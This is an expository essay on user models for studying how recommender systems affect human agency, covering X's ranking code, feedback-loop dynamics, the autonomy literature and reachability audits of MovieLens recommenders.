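# Modelling users to study how recommenders affect human agency

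## Recommenders, users and the loop between them

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that picks the few items a particular person will see from a collection too large to look through. Recommenders order the posts in a social media feed, the films on a streaming service's front page and the products in an online shop. They work from records of what people clicked, watched, rated, bought or skipped. But people can only click on what they see, so much of this recorded behaviour is a response to earlier recommendations. This loop makes it hard to establish how a recommender affects human agency, a person's capacity to form aims and act on them. A feed that closely fits someone's tastes may be serving tastes they already had, or it may have helped to produce those tastes over time, and the record of clicks could look much the same either way. Many researchers therefore build a user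 model, a formal or learned description of how a person responds to recommendations, and study the person and the recommender together.

### From candidates to a slate

X, formerly Twitter, makes a convenient example because the company has published much of its code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced how the 2025 version of that code assembles the "For You" timeline. When someone opens the app, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and the rest from accounts that models of the person's interests turn up. A ranking model then predicts 15 probabilities for each candidate: how likely this person is to like the post, reply to it, repost it and so on. The code multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results, and the sum is the post's base score. Filters before and after this step remove posts that are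 too old, that the person has already seen or that X's classifiers flag as unsafe, and a last stage mixes the survivors with advertisements. X (2026) gives the same scoring rule in the notes to its newer release of May:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \text{weight}_i \times P(\text{action}_i)$$

The system marks down authors who appear repeatedly, sorts the candidates by score, and keeps the top few. The slate is the list shown at one step. The recommender policy is the whole rule that maps a person's recorded history to the next slate.

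The weights can change which post ranks first. Bekavac and Mayer report that a file accompanying X's 2023 code gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. Suppose the model predicts that someone will like post A with probability 0.20 and reply to it with probability 0.002, and that the figures for post B are 0.05 and 0.01. With equal weights, A scores 0.202 and B scores 0.06. With the 27-to-1 weighting, A scores 0.254 and B scores 0.32, so B ranks first even though the person is four times less likely to like it. Nobody outside X knows the current weights, because all 30 ranking weights in the code that Bekavac and Mayer audited default to zero and X sets the real ones elsewhere. The code does show which reactions the system predicts.

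After the person reacts or scrolls past, the platform records what happened, and the record changes later slates in two ways. X's ranking model takes the person's recent engagement history as an input, so a single new like can alter the next slate without any change to the model. At longer intervals, a platform also retrains the model on its users' accumulated behaviour. Outsiders generally don't know how often this retraining happens, and *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the main gaps in the evidence.

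Simpler recommenders predict star ratings. They give every person and every item a short list of numbers, called an embedding. To predict a rating, the system multiplies the person's numbers by the item's numbers, entry by entry, and adds up the products. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions come close to the ratings people have given, and each new rating shifts them again. The method treats the person's numbers as an estimate of preferences that don't change.

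### Two coupled systems

The feedback loop is what follows from all this: recommendations change behaviour, the behaviour becomes data, and the data change later recommendations. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, put the loop into the mathematics of dynamical systems. A dynamical system has a state, which carries over from one moment to the next, an update rule, which computes the new state from the old one and an input, and an output, which is the part an observer can measure. In symbols,

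$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t), \qquad y_t = g(x_t, u_t, w_t)$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ the input, $y$ the output and $w$ any disturbance from outside, such as chance or the time of year.

Both sides of the loop fit this form. The recommender's state is its current estimate of what people want, and its output is the slate. The user's state is whatever in the person affects the next reaction (preferences, opinions, patience), and the output is a click, a rating or some minutes of watching. The recommender's output is the user's input, and the outputs of all the users together are the recommender's input at the next step. Dean and colleagues also require the user's state to depend on what the recommender shows. In 2024 they wrote that the design of AI systems "rarely" accounts for this mutual shaping. The journal version, published under the same title by Dean, Dong and colleagues (2025),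 uses "only sometimes" instead.

Their worked example concerns boredom with videos. The user's state is an attention span. Half of it carries over from each step to the next, and the quality of the latest video tops it up:

attention next step = 0.5 × attention now + video quality

watch time = video quality × attention now

If quality stays constant at $q$, attention settles at the value that the update leaves unchanged. Setting $a = 0.5a + q$ gives $a = 2q$, so long-run watch time is $q \times 2q = 2q^2$. With quality at 1, attention and watch time are both 2. Now suppose the platform cuts quality to 0.4 and leaves it there.

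| Step | Quality | Attention | Watch time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| First step after | 0.4 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| Second | 0.4 | 1.40 | 0.56 |
| Third | 0.4 | 1.10 | 0.44 |
| Fourth | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Long run | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.32 |

Watch time falls 2.5-fold in the first step, in proportion to quality, because the person still has the attention that the better videos built up. In the long run it falls 6.25-fold, so a platform that tested the change for one step would badly underestimate the damage. It would also underestimate the benefit of raising quality from 0.4 back to 1, which multiplies watch time by 2.5 at first and by 6.25 in the end. The equations are an illustration, and nobody fitted the 0.5 to real viewers. But an analyst who assumes that attention is constant will get the long-run effect wrong here however much one-step data there is, because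 that assumption leaves out how the user's attention changes.

### Loops that leave the user unchanged

A feedback loop can run and do harm without changing the person. Suppose someone likes jazz and folk equally, but their first few clicks happen to be on jazz. The system raises its estimate of how much they like jazz and fills the next slates with it. Most of their new clicks are then on jazz too, because there is little else to click on. After a month, the feed is nearly all jazz, though the person's tastes haven't changed. Dean and colleagues agree that this is a feedback loop, but they exclude such cases from their definition because only the system's estimate has changed.

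Predictive policing shows the same mechanism more starkly. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation by Ensign and others in which a program sends officers each day to the districts with the highest predicted crime, then uses their reports to update its predictions. Officers find more crime where there are more officers, so the program keeps sending them to the same districts, and its estimates of where crime occurs drift away from the historical data. This can happen even if crime itself doesn't move.

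The difference affects what could be done about it. If only the estimate is wrong, showing the jazz listener some folk will produce folk clicks, and the estimate should recover. If a year of jazz has changed the listener's taste, the folk may get no clicks, and the system's estimate will then be accurate. Whether that is a problem depends on how the change came about and whether the listener wanted it, and clicks don't show either of these.

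*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a field experiment that a real feed changes real users. In the summer of 2023, the experimenters randomly assigned active American users of X to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. About 1,200 of these had previously used the chronological feed. Within this group, people assigned to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations relative to those who stayed on the chronological feed, and were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account. The experimenters found no significant effect on party identification or hostility towards the other party. Among the much larger group who started on the algorithmic feed, switching to the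 chronological one had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this asymmetry partly to people continuing to follow accounts they began following under the algorithm after it is switched off.

A list of followed accounts sits on the platform's servers, and by itself its persistence would say little about anyone's mind. The survey answers are what show a change in the user. (The effects are small, and the users had picked their starting feeds themselves, so some of the asymmetry may come from the two groups being different sorts of people.)

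### Why researchers turned from bubbles to loops

For most of the 2010s people discussed these worries under other names, especially the "filter bubble", in which personalisation cuts someone off from information that doesn't fit. Researchers have measured very different things under that term, and Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) collected examples in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*. One study measured what people read, using the share of a person's visits to news sites that went to sites of the opposite political slant. Another measured what the system offered, using the average slant of the videos that YouTube recommended. The two could reach opposite conclusions and both be right. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) classified 144 studies and found that researchers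 often use "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" interchangeably, and that "polarisation" has at least twelve definitions.

Stray and colleagues proposed studying three quantities: what people engage with, what the recommender shows them, and what they think. These form a causal loop in which engagement affects what the recommender shows, which affects what people think, which in turn affects what they engage with. Only the first link is part of the algorithm. The other two depend on human psychology and everything else in a person's life, so redesigning the recommender affects them only indirectly.

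Some evidence supports each link on its own. Automated accounts that watch one kind of video are shown more of that kind. Facebook raised voter turnout with a message at the top of the feed, and in another experiment changed the emotions people expressed by changing what they saw. The link from thought to engagement looks weak on average, and strong partisans seem to engage with the other side's content more than moderates do. Stray and colleagues concluded that every link probably exists in some form, with small and context-dependent effects, but that the studies' measures differed too much to combine their results into a complete loop. The only study they knew of that covered all the links used a simulation. The later experiment on X is an advance because it measured feeds, attitudes and behaviour in the same people, but it randomised only the feed, so it cannot isolate the effect of changed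 attitudes on later engagement.

Pedreschi and colleagues use the term human-AI coevolution for a process in which people and algorithms continuously influence each other, and they want a field of research devoted to it. They acknowledge that librarians and television advertising shaped people's choices long before recommenders did, but they think recommenders have made this influence more pervasive, persuasive, traceable, rapid and complex all at once. Traceability should be the most useful of these changes for modelling users, since platforms log both the recommendation and the response. But published data typically contain people's choices without the recommendations that came before, so researchers can't easily separate the influence of the recommendations from people's prior tastes.

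### What a user model contains

When a recommender and its user are described as coupled systems, the user model specifies the user's state, how that state changes and what behaviour it produces.

The choice rule determines what a person picks from a slate, given their current preferences. In a crude rule, the person always picks their favourite item on offer. More realistic rules assign each item a probability and leave some probability for picking nothing. Preference dynamics describe how preferences change after exposure or choice. In the boredom example, the watch-time equation serves as the choice rule and the attention equation as the preference dynamics. Modellers disagree about what triggers preference change (seeing an item, choosing it, or rating it) and about its direction, since people drift towards what they see in some models and away from it in others.

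A third part covers the decision to stay or leave. In some of the models that Dean and colleagues review, the user quits with a fixed probability at each step. In others, the probability depends on the quality of the last recommendations. Researchers can easily forget this part and misread their results. If the users a recommender serves worst leave first, average satisfaction among those who remain can rise even though the recommender has not improved for anyone.

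### Three senses of agency

One sense of agency is control over what the recommender shows. Users exercise it when they avoid clicking on a celebrity story for fear that similar stories will fill their feed. Dean and colleagues cite models of this behaviour, in which users choose what to engage with in order to curate their own feeds. Platforms also provide more direct tools, such as "Not interested", muting and blocking. X's score includes predictions of all three actions. X gives blocking and muting negative weights but does not disclose their size.

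Another is a say in how one's preferences change. A man who has given up gambling may want his interest in football odds to fade, and it matters to him whether his feed lets that happen. Even with excellent control over each slate, he could lack this say if every evening he picks, from a fair range of options, the clip that sustains the interest. But a change in preferences doesn't prove that someone has lost agency, because people often choose to change their tastes, for example by following a critic to learn to enjoy opera.

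The last is the ability to decline, whether by closing the app at eleven as planned or by using the service without its personalised feed. The European Union's Digital Services Act protects part of this ability by requiring very large platforms to offer at least one recommender option that does not rely on profiling. The value of this option depends on whether and when people use it. In the experiment on X, 76% of participants had been using the default algorithmic feed, although the chronological one was available to them all. Those who switched the algorithm off kept the accounts they had started following while it was on, so their chronological feeds still reflected some of its earlier recommendations.

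## The argument that studying agency requires a model of the user

A log of slates and clicks doesn't show what else a person could have got the feed to show them, whether they wanted their tastes to move, or whether they meant to close the app an hour earlier. The case for studying these matters with a user model runs roughly as follows:

1. What a recommender does to a person depends on how the person responds, and the response shapes later recommendations.
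2. Effects on agency include what people come to want and do over time, also under policies that nobody has deployed yet.
3. Nobody can predict such a course of events without assumptions about how people respond.

So a study of how a recommender affects agency needs a user model.

Step 2 uses the word "include", so it strictly follows only that some questions about agency need a user model. Most of the disagreement is about which ones. The strength of the conclusion also depends on what counts as a user model. In the weakest sense, almost every forecast contains one, because even "tastes stay fixed" is an assumption about how people respond. The claim that researchers should write down preference dynamics, fit them to data and run them in a simulation is much stronger.

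### One premise, two conclusions

In *Recommendations and User Agency*, Dean, Rich and Recht (2019) gave an early statement of the argument's central step but drew the opposite conclusion from it. They wrote that any conclusion about a recommender's likely effects treats people as part of the system, and that "the validity of these conclusions hinges on modeling human behavior". They therefore asked instead which videos someone might never see, even after drastically changing what they watch. The answer depends on the recommender and the controls it offers, so finding it doesn't require guessing what the person will probably do.

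Four years later, *In the Mirror* (2023), a report from a short research event called the Agency Challenge, started from nearly the same premise. It argues that understanding how recommendations affect user agency requires counting people as part of the loop, and that this "necessitates modelling human behaviour". The report then proposes to do this with chess programs that imitate individual players. It cites the 2019 paper in the sentence just before, for a different point, but doesn't mention that the paper argued for avoiding models of human behaviour.

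The 2023 claim drops the word "likely" from the 2019 claim and adds "user agency". The 2019 claim was only that anyone who wants to know the *likely* effects has to model behaviour. The 2023 claim covers effects on agency in general, so it holds only if all of those effects concern what is likely to happen. Dean, Rich and Recht had already offered a counterexample by listing what a user could in principle reach. However, the 2023 report is largely about self-reinforcing habits and beliefs, which such a list doesn't capture.

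Curmei, Dean and Recht continued the earlier line of work in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability* (2021), which "eschews behavior models". They acknowledged that they would need such a model to say how often people are likely to reach an item, as opposed to how often they could at best. Even in 2019, Dean, Rich and Recht had not avoided user models entirely. They also wanted to say how *difficult* it would be for someone to change their recommendations, so they had to assign a difficulty to each action. They used the distance between a new rating and the person's old one or, for an unrated item, the rating that the system predicted. They conceded that this "assumes a level of model validity". In effect, they were using the recommender's own predictions in place of a user model. Sarah Dean was later first author of the 2024 paper on coupled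 systems, in which half of the mathematics describes the user's changing state.

### Does the effect depend on the person?

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, provide a good way to test step 1. They describe a recommender as a software agent whose reward depends on what the user does. In their idealised model, the agent and the user each pick the action with the highest expected utility:

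$$EU(a, s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid a, s)\, U(a, s')$$

Here $s$ is the current situation and $a$ is an action. $P$ is the chooser's belief about where the action will lead, and $U$ is how much they would value the result. Real people take shortcuts instead of working this out, and software can exploit the shortcuts too.

Each part of the model gives the agent a different way to influence someone. Coercion takes actions away or attaches conditions to them, as when an app won't play a video until the user has watched an advert. Deception makes an action look more rewarding than it is, and clickbait is the usual example. Trading offers the user options that benefit both sides. Nudging works on the shortcuts, for instance through the order of a list or a pre-selected default. Burr and colleagues also describe "second-order effects", lasting changes to the user's beliefs or values. For example,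 a reader who sees only one side of a dispute may come to think that everyone agrees with that side.

An observer usually can't tell from the slate which of these is happening. The same clip at the top of a list may be a trade for someone who would have looked for it and a nudge for someone who takes whatever comes first, which supports step 1. Coercion is an exception, because an advert that nobody can skip restricts everyone who sees it.

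There are other exceptions. *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* rejects the idea that machine recommendations inherently undermine autonomy. Spotify doesn't coerce anyone by suggesting a song, although opaque, highly personalised steering raises fair concerns about manipulation. But if the catalogue lacks a listener's favourite niche genre, the listener has fewer meaningful options no matter how they respond. So step 1 is right about influence, but studying what a system withholds from people or forces on them doesn't require a model of the user.

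The evidence about real feeds leaves little doubt about the second half of step 1, that responses shape later recommendations. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) criticises several studies for leaving out the other half of the loop, how recommended content changes preferences over time. It also describes a result from 2021 that a model with fixed opinions could not have produced: a recommender that matched items by content made opinions more extreme, and the more extreme opinions raised engagement.

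### What counts as an effect on agency

Whether to accept step 2 depends partly on how one defines agency. *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* separates autonomy as agency, where people can act on their own beliefs and values, from autonomy as authenticity, where their choices fit who they really are. (It adds a relational conception, on which relationships and institutions affect how far people can govern themselves.) Someone who cares only about control over the next slate can consistently reject step 2. Rejecting it is much harder for someone who cares about authenticity, because whether a taste is a person's own seems to depend on how they came by it.

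Burr and colleagues draw on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom an autonomous choice has to fit the person's higher-order desires, meaning their desires about what to desire. Other accounts look at the opportunities a person really has. Burr and colleagues conclude that nudges should be judged case by case, since a nudge can promote or restrict autonomy and, separately, leave the person better or worse off. A prompt to stop and think before sharing an angry article may promote autonomy, while a well-chosen default may benefit someone by leaving them out of the decision.

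This makes the user model harder to build than step 3 suggests. For the man who wants his interest in football odds to fade, a model could predict every click while representing only the interest and not his wish to lose it.

Burr and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment that shows how much people's clicks can differ from what they want. The experimenters collected pairs of articles from six news outlets, including the BBC. The articles in each pair had appeared in the same section on the same day, but one was much more popular. A program learned to score an article's appeal from its title and short description alone, and on data from 33 outlets it could predict better than chance which of two articles people would click. The scores it learned from BBC readers implied that those readers would prefer the *Daily Mirror*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Sun* to the BBC. Burr and colleagues suggest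 that such systems learn what people can't resist rather than what they want. A more mundane explanation is that people choose a news outlet for reasons, such as trust, that don't affect which headline they click once they are there. Under either explanation, a model that predicts clicks well can still be wrong about what readers prefer.

Asking users directly may be better than modelling them. In *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, Varshney (2020) argues that recommenders deprive people of liberty through their controlling influence. He thinks they often deprive people of agency as well, since users rarely give informed consent and usually face a take-it-or-leave-it offer. He proposes to measure these harms with the Index of Autonomous Functioning, a psychological questionnaire that measures how far people's actions fit their values, how much interest they take in their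 own experience, and how easily others control them. Averaging the scores over many users would give a rating of the system instead of the individual.

This needs no user model, but it does need an experiment, because the people who use a particular feed may have scored differently before they opened it. The index also measures a trait, so it may be slow to register a change. Varshney leaves open whether a mathematical definition could someday replace tests on human subjects. A user model is one candidate, though someone would first have to check its output against what people report.

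### What experiments can do without a user model

Step 3 is about prediction, but experimenters can often measure an effect instead of predicting it. If they assign people to feeds at random, the groups are alike on average at the start, so a large enough difference later is due to the feed, whatever the psychology behind it. In the field experiment on X, researchers found shifts in opinion this way without a theory of how opinions form. *In the Mirror* itself cites a study in which researchers paid people to stay off certain apps. The participants still used those apps less long afterwards, which is evidence of habit that doesn't depend on a model of habits. Burr and colleagues report a set of studies on 3.5 million people in which messages matched to a person's extraversion or openness to experience got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised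 ones.

For a policy that is already running, over the length of the experiment, I think this objection simply succeeds. Defenders of user models can reply that step 2 also covers policies that nobody has run, and a made-up case shows the difficulty. Suppose that 30% of someone's interest is in sport, and that the current feed matches this by showing 30% sport. The company is considering a new feed with 80% sport. Here are three rules for how the person might respond each week:

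- their interest moves a tenth of the way towards the share of sport in the feed;
- their interest doesn't move;
- they get fed up, and their interest moves away from the feed's share by a tenth of the gap.

As long as the feed matches the user's interest, there is no gap between them, so all three rules predict that the interest will stay at 30%, and more data from the current feed can't distinguish the rules. After five weeks of the new feed, the first rule predicts an interest of about 50%, the second 30%, and the third zero. Any forecast about the new feed has to assume one of these rules or a different one, and the data so far don't justify the choice.

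Testing a new feed on a random group of users would show how it affects their agency, and researchers should do this when it is quick and harmless. But some effects take years to appear, a company may have thousands of candidate policies, and it would be wrong to give people a feed just to find out whether it makes them gamble. In those cases, a user model can help researchers decide which policies are worth testing and which are too risky to test.

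Unfortunately, a model is also hardest to trust in these cases. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of AI agents, warns that simulated feedback may not match real behaviour, "especially when recommendations themselves influence future preferences". Step 3 may well be right that a forecast needs assumptions, but that doesn't mean anyone has good ones.

### Predictable people and easy targets

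Some objections accept that user models work but concern the consequences of using them. Curmei and colleagues write that a focus on accuracy "favors systems in which human behavior becomes as predictable as possible". A platform that always keeps whichever version of its software best predicts clicks may, over many rounds, end up keeping the versions whose users have become easiest to predict. Varshney cites an experiment in which people who were shown suggestions for their next word wrote more succinctly, more predictably and less colourfully.

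A researcher's model that only predicts old logs can't put this pressure on anyone, because nobody sees its output. The pressure arises when the same system predicts people, chooses what they see, and is rewarded for accurate predictions. Still, researchers also tend to judge their models by accuracy, which means that a person's deliberate change of course counts as a prediction error. If such changes are sometimes exercises of agency, the model treats some agency as noise. A study could at least report whom its model predicts badly, as well as the average error.

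The other worry is that an accurate model of how people respond can also be used to manipulate them. Burr and colleagues mention app developers who monitor players' attention and adjust a game just before the players lose interest and quit. They also point out that software could learn which nudges a particular person is most susceptible to. The usual replies are that platforms already have such models and that auditors need them to catch manipulation.

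I find the first reply only half convincing. X's code predicts 15 immediate reactions to a post, which is very different from predicting how a year of posts would change someone's tastes, so a good public model of preference dynamics might give platforms something new. The risk seems much lower if researchers publish estimates for whole populations but not for individuals, and population estimates are usually enough for a study that compares policies.

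### Getting what one asked for, with fewer options left

In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) go further than the worry about predictability. (Mitelut also co-organised the Agency Challenge.) They argue that an AI system can be truthful, understand exactly what people want and give it to them, and still reduce their agency, because one way to satisfy an intention is to change it. They expect such systems to simplify people, because simple wants are easier to satisfy than complicated ones. Their main concern is future AI with superhuman abilities, and they allow that preserving agency may not be critical for today's systems, which they describe as mainly focused on entertainment. But the same mechanism could operate in any system that recommends things and learns from approval.

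By agency they mean the future availability of options and freedoms that lead to well-being. Each goal $g_i$ open to a person at time $t$ has a value $f(g_{i,t})$, which reflects both how much it would contribute to well-being and whether the person can achieve it. Agency is the sum of these values:

$$F_t = \sum_i f(g_{i,t})$$

With a plain sum, a large gain in one goal could make up for the complete loss of others. To prevent this, they adjust the score for an action $a$:

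$$K'(F_t, a) = \sum_i U_i(a)\, f(g_{i,t+1})$$

The weight $U_i$ is 1 if goal $i$ keeps or gains value and a penalty factor $\zeta_i$ if it loses value.

The adjusted score doesn't work as written. Suppose three goals are worth 5, 3 and 2, and an action changes them to 12, 0 and 0. The plain sum rises from 10 to 12 even though two goals are lost. The adjusted score is also 12, since $12 + \zeta_2 \times 0 + \zeta_3 \times 0 = 12$. The penalty multiplies what remains of a goal, so it has no effect when a goal is lost completely, which is the case it was introduced for. Subtracting a penalty for the size of each drop would fix this. The broader proposal, that a system should weigh effects on agency separately from approval, doesn't depend on this formula.

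Simulations by Mitelut and colleagues show how options could disappear. A simulated person chooses 10,000 times among four options with the same long-run average reward. If only random outside influences affect how much the person values each option, all four stay in use. The researchers then add an AI adviser that recommends whatever it estimates the person values most, and its advice shifts the person's valuations by 1/200 of the size of the random influence. By the end, all of the person's reward comes from one option. The person's choices still narrow, but less, if the adviser knows only the person's starting values. A hard limit on how far the adviser may shift a valuation preserves more of the variety.

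Such a small nudge matters because steady pushes add up, while random ones mostly cancel out. For example, 10,000 random steps of one unit up or down typically leave a value about 100 units from where it started, while 10,000 steady pushes of 1/200 of a unit move it by 50.

But the result also depends on the assumption that recommending an option makes the person value it more. If people tired of whatever the adviser recommended, the same adviser might keep them moving among all four options. So the simulation is a small user model, and its conclusion about agency depends on how Mitelut and colleagues assumed preferences change, as step 3 would suggest. The simulated person also earns considerably more reward with the adviser than without. The simulation can't show whether someone content with one favourite option has lost anything important, because that is a question about values.

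Mitelut and colleagues consider the objection that people want to keep their agency, so a system that really followed their intentions would preserve it. They reply that people may not notice the loss. Psychologists have found that people's sense of control can differ from their actual control, so people may approve of recommendations that leave them with less control. Yet Mitelut and colleagues also say they would accept intent alignment if it included preserving people's long-term agency, which makes the disagreement smaller than their title suggests. They also consider the objection that people have always given up some liberties to live safely among others. In reply, they ask who would get to make that bargain with AI on everyone's behalf, and whether it could ever be safe.

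The most important objection for studying recommenders is computational. To score an action, the system would have to predict how it changes the future goals of everyone it affects, which requires a user model for each person that includes how their preferences change. Proponents of such scoring agree that a perfect solution may be intractable and suggest checking actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a start. This check should need much less prediction, but it would miss a good deal, since a feed can narrow someone's interests for years without obviously violating any article of the Declaration.

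### Matching the method to the question

Researchers can answer some questions by asking users, without a user model or an experiment. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025) studied participants as they tried out new controls for a recommender. Having many options was not enough for them, and they also wanted to see what their actions had changed. This is good evidence about how participants experienced control, but it doesn't establish how much control they had. In the table, "neither" means that researchers can get an answer by inspecting the system or asking its users.

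| Study question | What it needs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Could a user ever get a given item into their slate? | Neither | The answer depends on the recommender policy and the controls on offer. |
| How likely are users to get it there? | User model | The answer depends on which actions people tend to take. |
| Does the service force adverts on people, or lack a feed without profiling? | Neither | Researchers can inspect the service. |
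| Do users feel in control, or regret the time they spend? | Neither | Researchers can ask them, though the answers won't show what caused the feeling. |
| Does the current feed change opinions, habits or scores on an autonomy questionnaire? | Experiment | Random assignment separates the feed's effect from differences between users. |
| How would an untested feed change people's interests over several years? | User model | Nobody can observe this yet. Short experiments can test some of the model's assumptions. |
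| Which of a thousand possible limits on steering would keep the most options open? | User model, then an experiment | The model narrows the field, and the experiment tests the limits that remain. |
| Did the feed change people's tastes in ways they welcome? | Experiment | Random assignment shows whether the feed caused the change, and the users can say whether they welcome it. |

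## Measuring a user's options without predicting the user

Some items may stay out of a person's reach whatever they do, even if they re-rate everything they have watched. A researcher can find these items by examining the recommender alone. For simple recommenders this calculation takes little compute, so it makes sense to run it before building a user model. The calculation measures only one kind of agency, control over what the recommender shows.

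### Recourse and availability

In their 2019 paper on user agency, Dean and colleagues start from the ratings someone has given and the ways in which the service lets them change those ratings. A user can reach an item if at least one allowed change would make the system recommend it. What is allowed depends on the interface. With "history edits", people can change any rating they have already given. With "reactions", the old ratings stay fixed and people can only rate the batch of items that the system has just shown them. For each item, the calculation looks for the least demanding change that works:

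$$\min_{\mathbf{r} \in \mathcal{M}(\mathbf{r}_u)} \text{cost}(\mathbf{r}; \mathbf{r}_u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad i \in \pi(\mathbf{r})$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_u$ is the user's current set of ratings, $\mathcal{M}(\mathbf{r}_u)$ contains every set of ratings the user could change it to, and $\pi$ is the recommender policy. Item $i$ is unreachable for this user if no set of ratings in $\mathcal{M}(\mathbf{r}_u)$ makes the policy return it.

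Recourse is the percentage of unseen items that a particular user can reach. Availability is the percentage of all items that at least one user can reach. Suppose a catalogue has 1,000 films, and someone who has seen 200 of them can reach 600 of the other 800. Their recourse is 75%. If 50 films are unreachable for every user, availability is 95%, and the makers of those 50 films can't build an audience through recommendations.

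### A film that nobody gets

In this example, a recommender predicts ratings from embeddings and recommends the film with the highest predicted rating. Each embedding has two numbers, and the catalogue has five films. The table shows each film's predicted rating for three users.

| Film | User at (1, 0.2) | User at (0.7, 0.7) | User at (−0.5, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.70 | −0.50 |
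| (0, 1) | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| (−1, 0) | −1.00 | −0.70 | 0.50 |
| (0, −1) | −0.20 | −0.70 | −0.90 |
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.12 |

The last film never comes first, even for the user at (0.7, 0.7), whose tastes point exactly in its direction. The reason is that its embedding is a weighted average of three others:

$$(0.3, 0.3) = 0.5\,(1, 0) + 0.3\,(0, 1) + 0.2\,(-1, 0)$$

Its score is therefore always the same weighted average of those films' scores, which can't exceed the highest of them. It can at most tie, which happens for a user at (0, 0), who gives every film a score of zero.

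The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. The first four films are at the corners of a diamond, and the fifth is inside it. Dean and colleagues proved in general that when a system like this recommends one item at a time, the available items are exactly those at the corners of the hull.

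The result depends on conditions that an auditor needs to check. Most services skip what people have already seen. Once someone has watched (1, 0), the remaining films have a smaller hull with (0.3, 0.3) as one of its corners, so a user at (1, 0) would be recommended that film. A longer slate can also include it, since it already ranks second for the user at (1, 0.2). Many models also add a fixed bonus to each item's score, and a large enough bonus can rank an item first even if it lies inside the hull.

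A film is available if some position on the map leads to it, but a particular user may not be able to reach that position. Someone who can change just one rating can move their embedding only along a line, which may miss the film's region. Dean and colleagues showed that users can reach every available item if they control at least as many ratings as the embedding has numbers (the model's latent dimension), provided that the films they rate point in independent directions and that ratings can take any value. For a model with 512 dimensions, this guarantee requires 512 suitable ratings, so users need more extensive controls when models are more complex.

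### The MovieLens audit

Checking exactly which films can enter a slate of five or ten takes too much computation for a real catalogue, so Dean and colleagues used a quick test. They placed an imaginary user at a film's embedding and checked whether the film made that user's slate. They lengthened the slate to allow for films that people had already seen, so a film could rank behind those and still pass.

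A film that passes is certainly available, but one that fails may be too. A sixth film added to the example at (0.1, 0.95) would fail, because for a user at that position it scores about 0.91 while the film at (0, 1) scores 0.95. But it would still be available, because for a user at (1, 1) it scores 1.05, higher than any other film.

Dean and colleagues applied the test to models trained on MovieLens 10M, a public set of about 10 million ratings that 71,567 people gave to 10,681 films. With 16 dimensions, about 60% of the films passed for users who had seen fewer than 100. With 256 or 512 dimensions, about 99% passed even for the shortest slates in the audit. They describe the 16-dimensional model as having "only about 60% availability", which is stronger than their test supports, because some of the roughly 4,300 films that failed may be reachable from another position.

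The failing films had fewer ratings and lower average ratings than the others, though the two groups overlapped. If people can't get these films recommended, they won't rate them, and later versions of the model may keep leaving them out. Dean and colleagues raised this possibility but didn't test it.

They then examined recourse for 100 randomly chosen users, counting only the 1,000 most-rated films, which makes recourse look better than it is. When people could edit their histories, those with longer histories could reach more films, up to a limit. With small models, this limit was low and reached early, while with large models, reach kept growing even for people who had rated many films. When people could only react to five new films, the smaller models instead gave more recourse. A model can thus make nearly every film available to some possible user and still give little control to someone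 who rates five films at a time.

The choice of those five films also mattered. At every model size, people could reach slightly more films after rating five random unseen films than after rating the five that the model expected them to like best. In another test, with 20 films to rate and one target film, the random set also made the target easier to reach. This fits the paper's bound on the difficulty of recourse. The bound grows when the films a person can rate resemble each other. Five films that all suit someone's known tastes are likely to be similar, so their ratings push the person's embedding in similar directions. When a service picks films for new users to rate, it could choose a set that gives them control as well as revealing their tastes.

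### When the recommender picks partly by chance

Many recommenders leave some of the choice to chance, so that they can learn about items they would otherwise never show. An item is then more or less likely to appear, rather than reachable or not. Curmei and colleagues define maximum reachability as the highest probability of recommendation that a user could bring about by any allowed action:

$$\rho^{\star}(u,i) = \max_{\mathbf{a} \in \mathcal{A}_u} P(\text{the system recommends } i \text{ to } u \text{ after action } \mathbf{a})$$

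The set $\mathcal{A}_u$ contains the actions that the interface allows, such as changing ten particular ratings. Lift compares the result with the probability $\rho_0$ that the item has if the user does nothing strategic:

$$\lambda^{\star}(u,i) = \frac{\rho^{\star}(u,i)}{\rho_0(u,i)}$$

If a user can raise a film's chance of being recommended from 1% to 20%, the lift is 20. Curmei and colleagues treat lift as a measure of agency because it isolates what the user's own actions add.

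The form of chance they study is soft-max selection, which turns scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta s_j}}$$

A higher $\beta$ means less randomness, and as it grows the rule approaches always picking the top item. In the five-film example, more randomness helps the film that nobody could get and weakens everyone else's control:

| | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
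| Chance of film (0.3, 0.3) for the user at (0.7, 0.7) | 23% | 3% |
| Chance of film (1, 0) for a user at (0.7, 0) | 35% | 99% |

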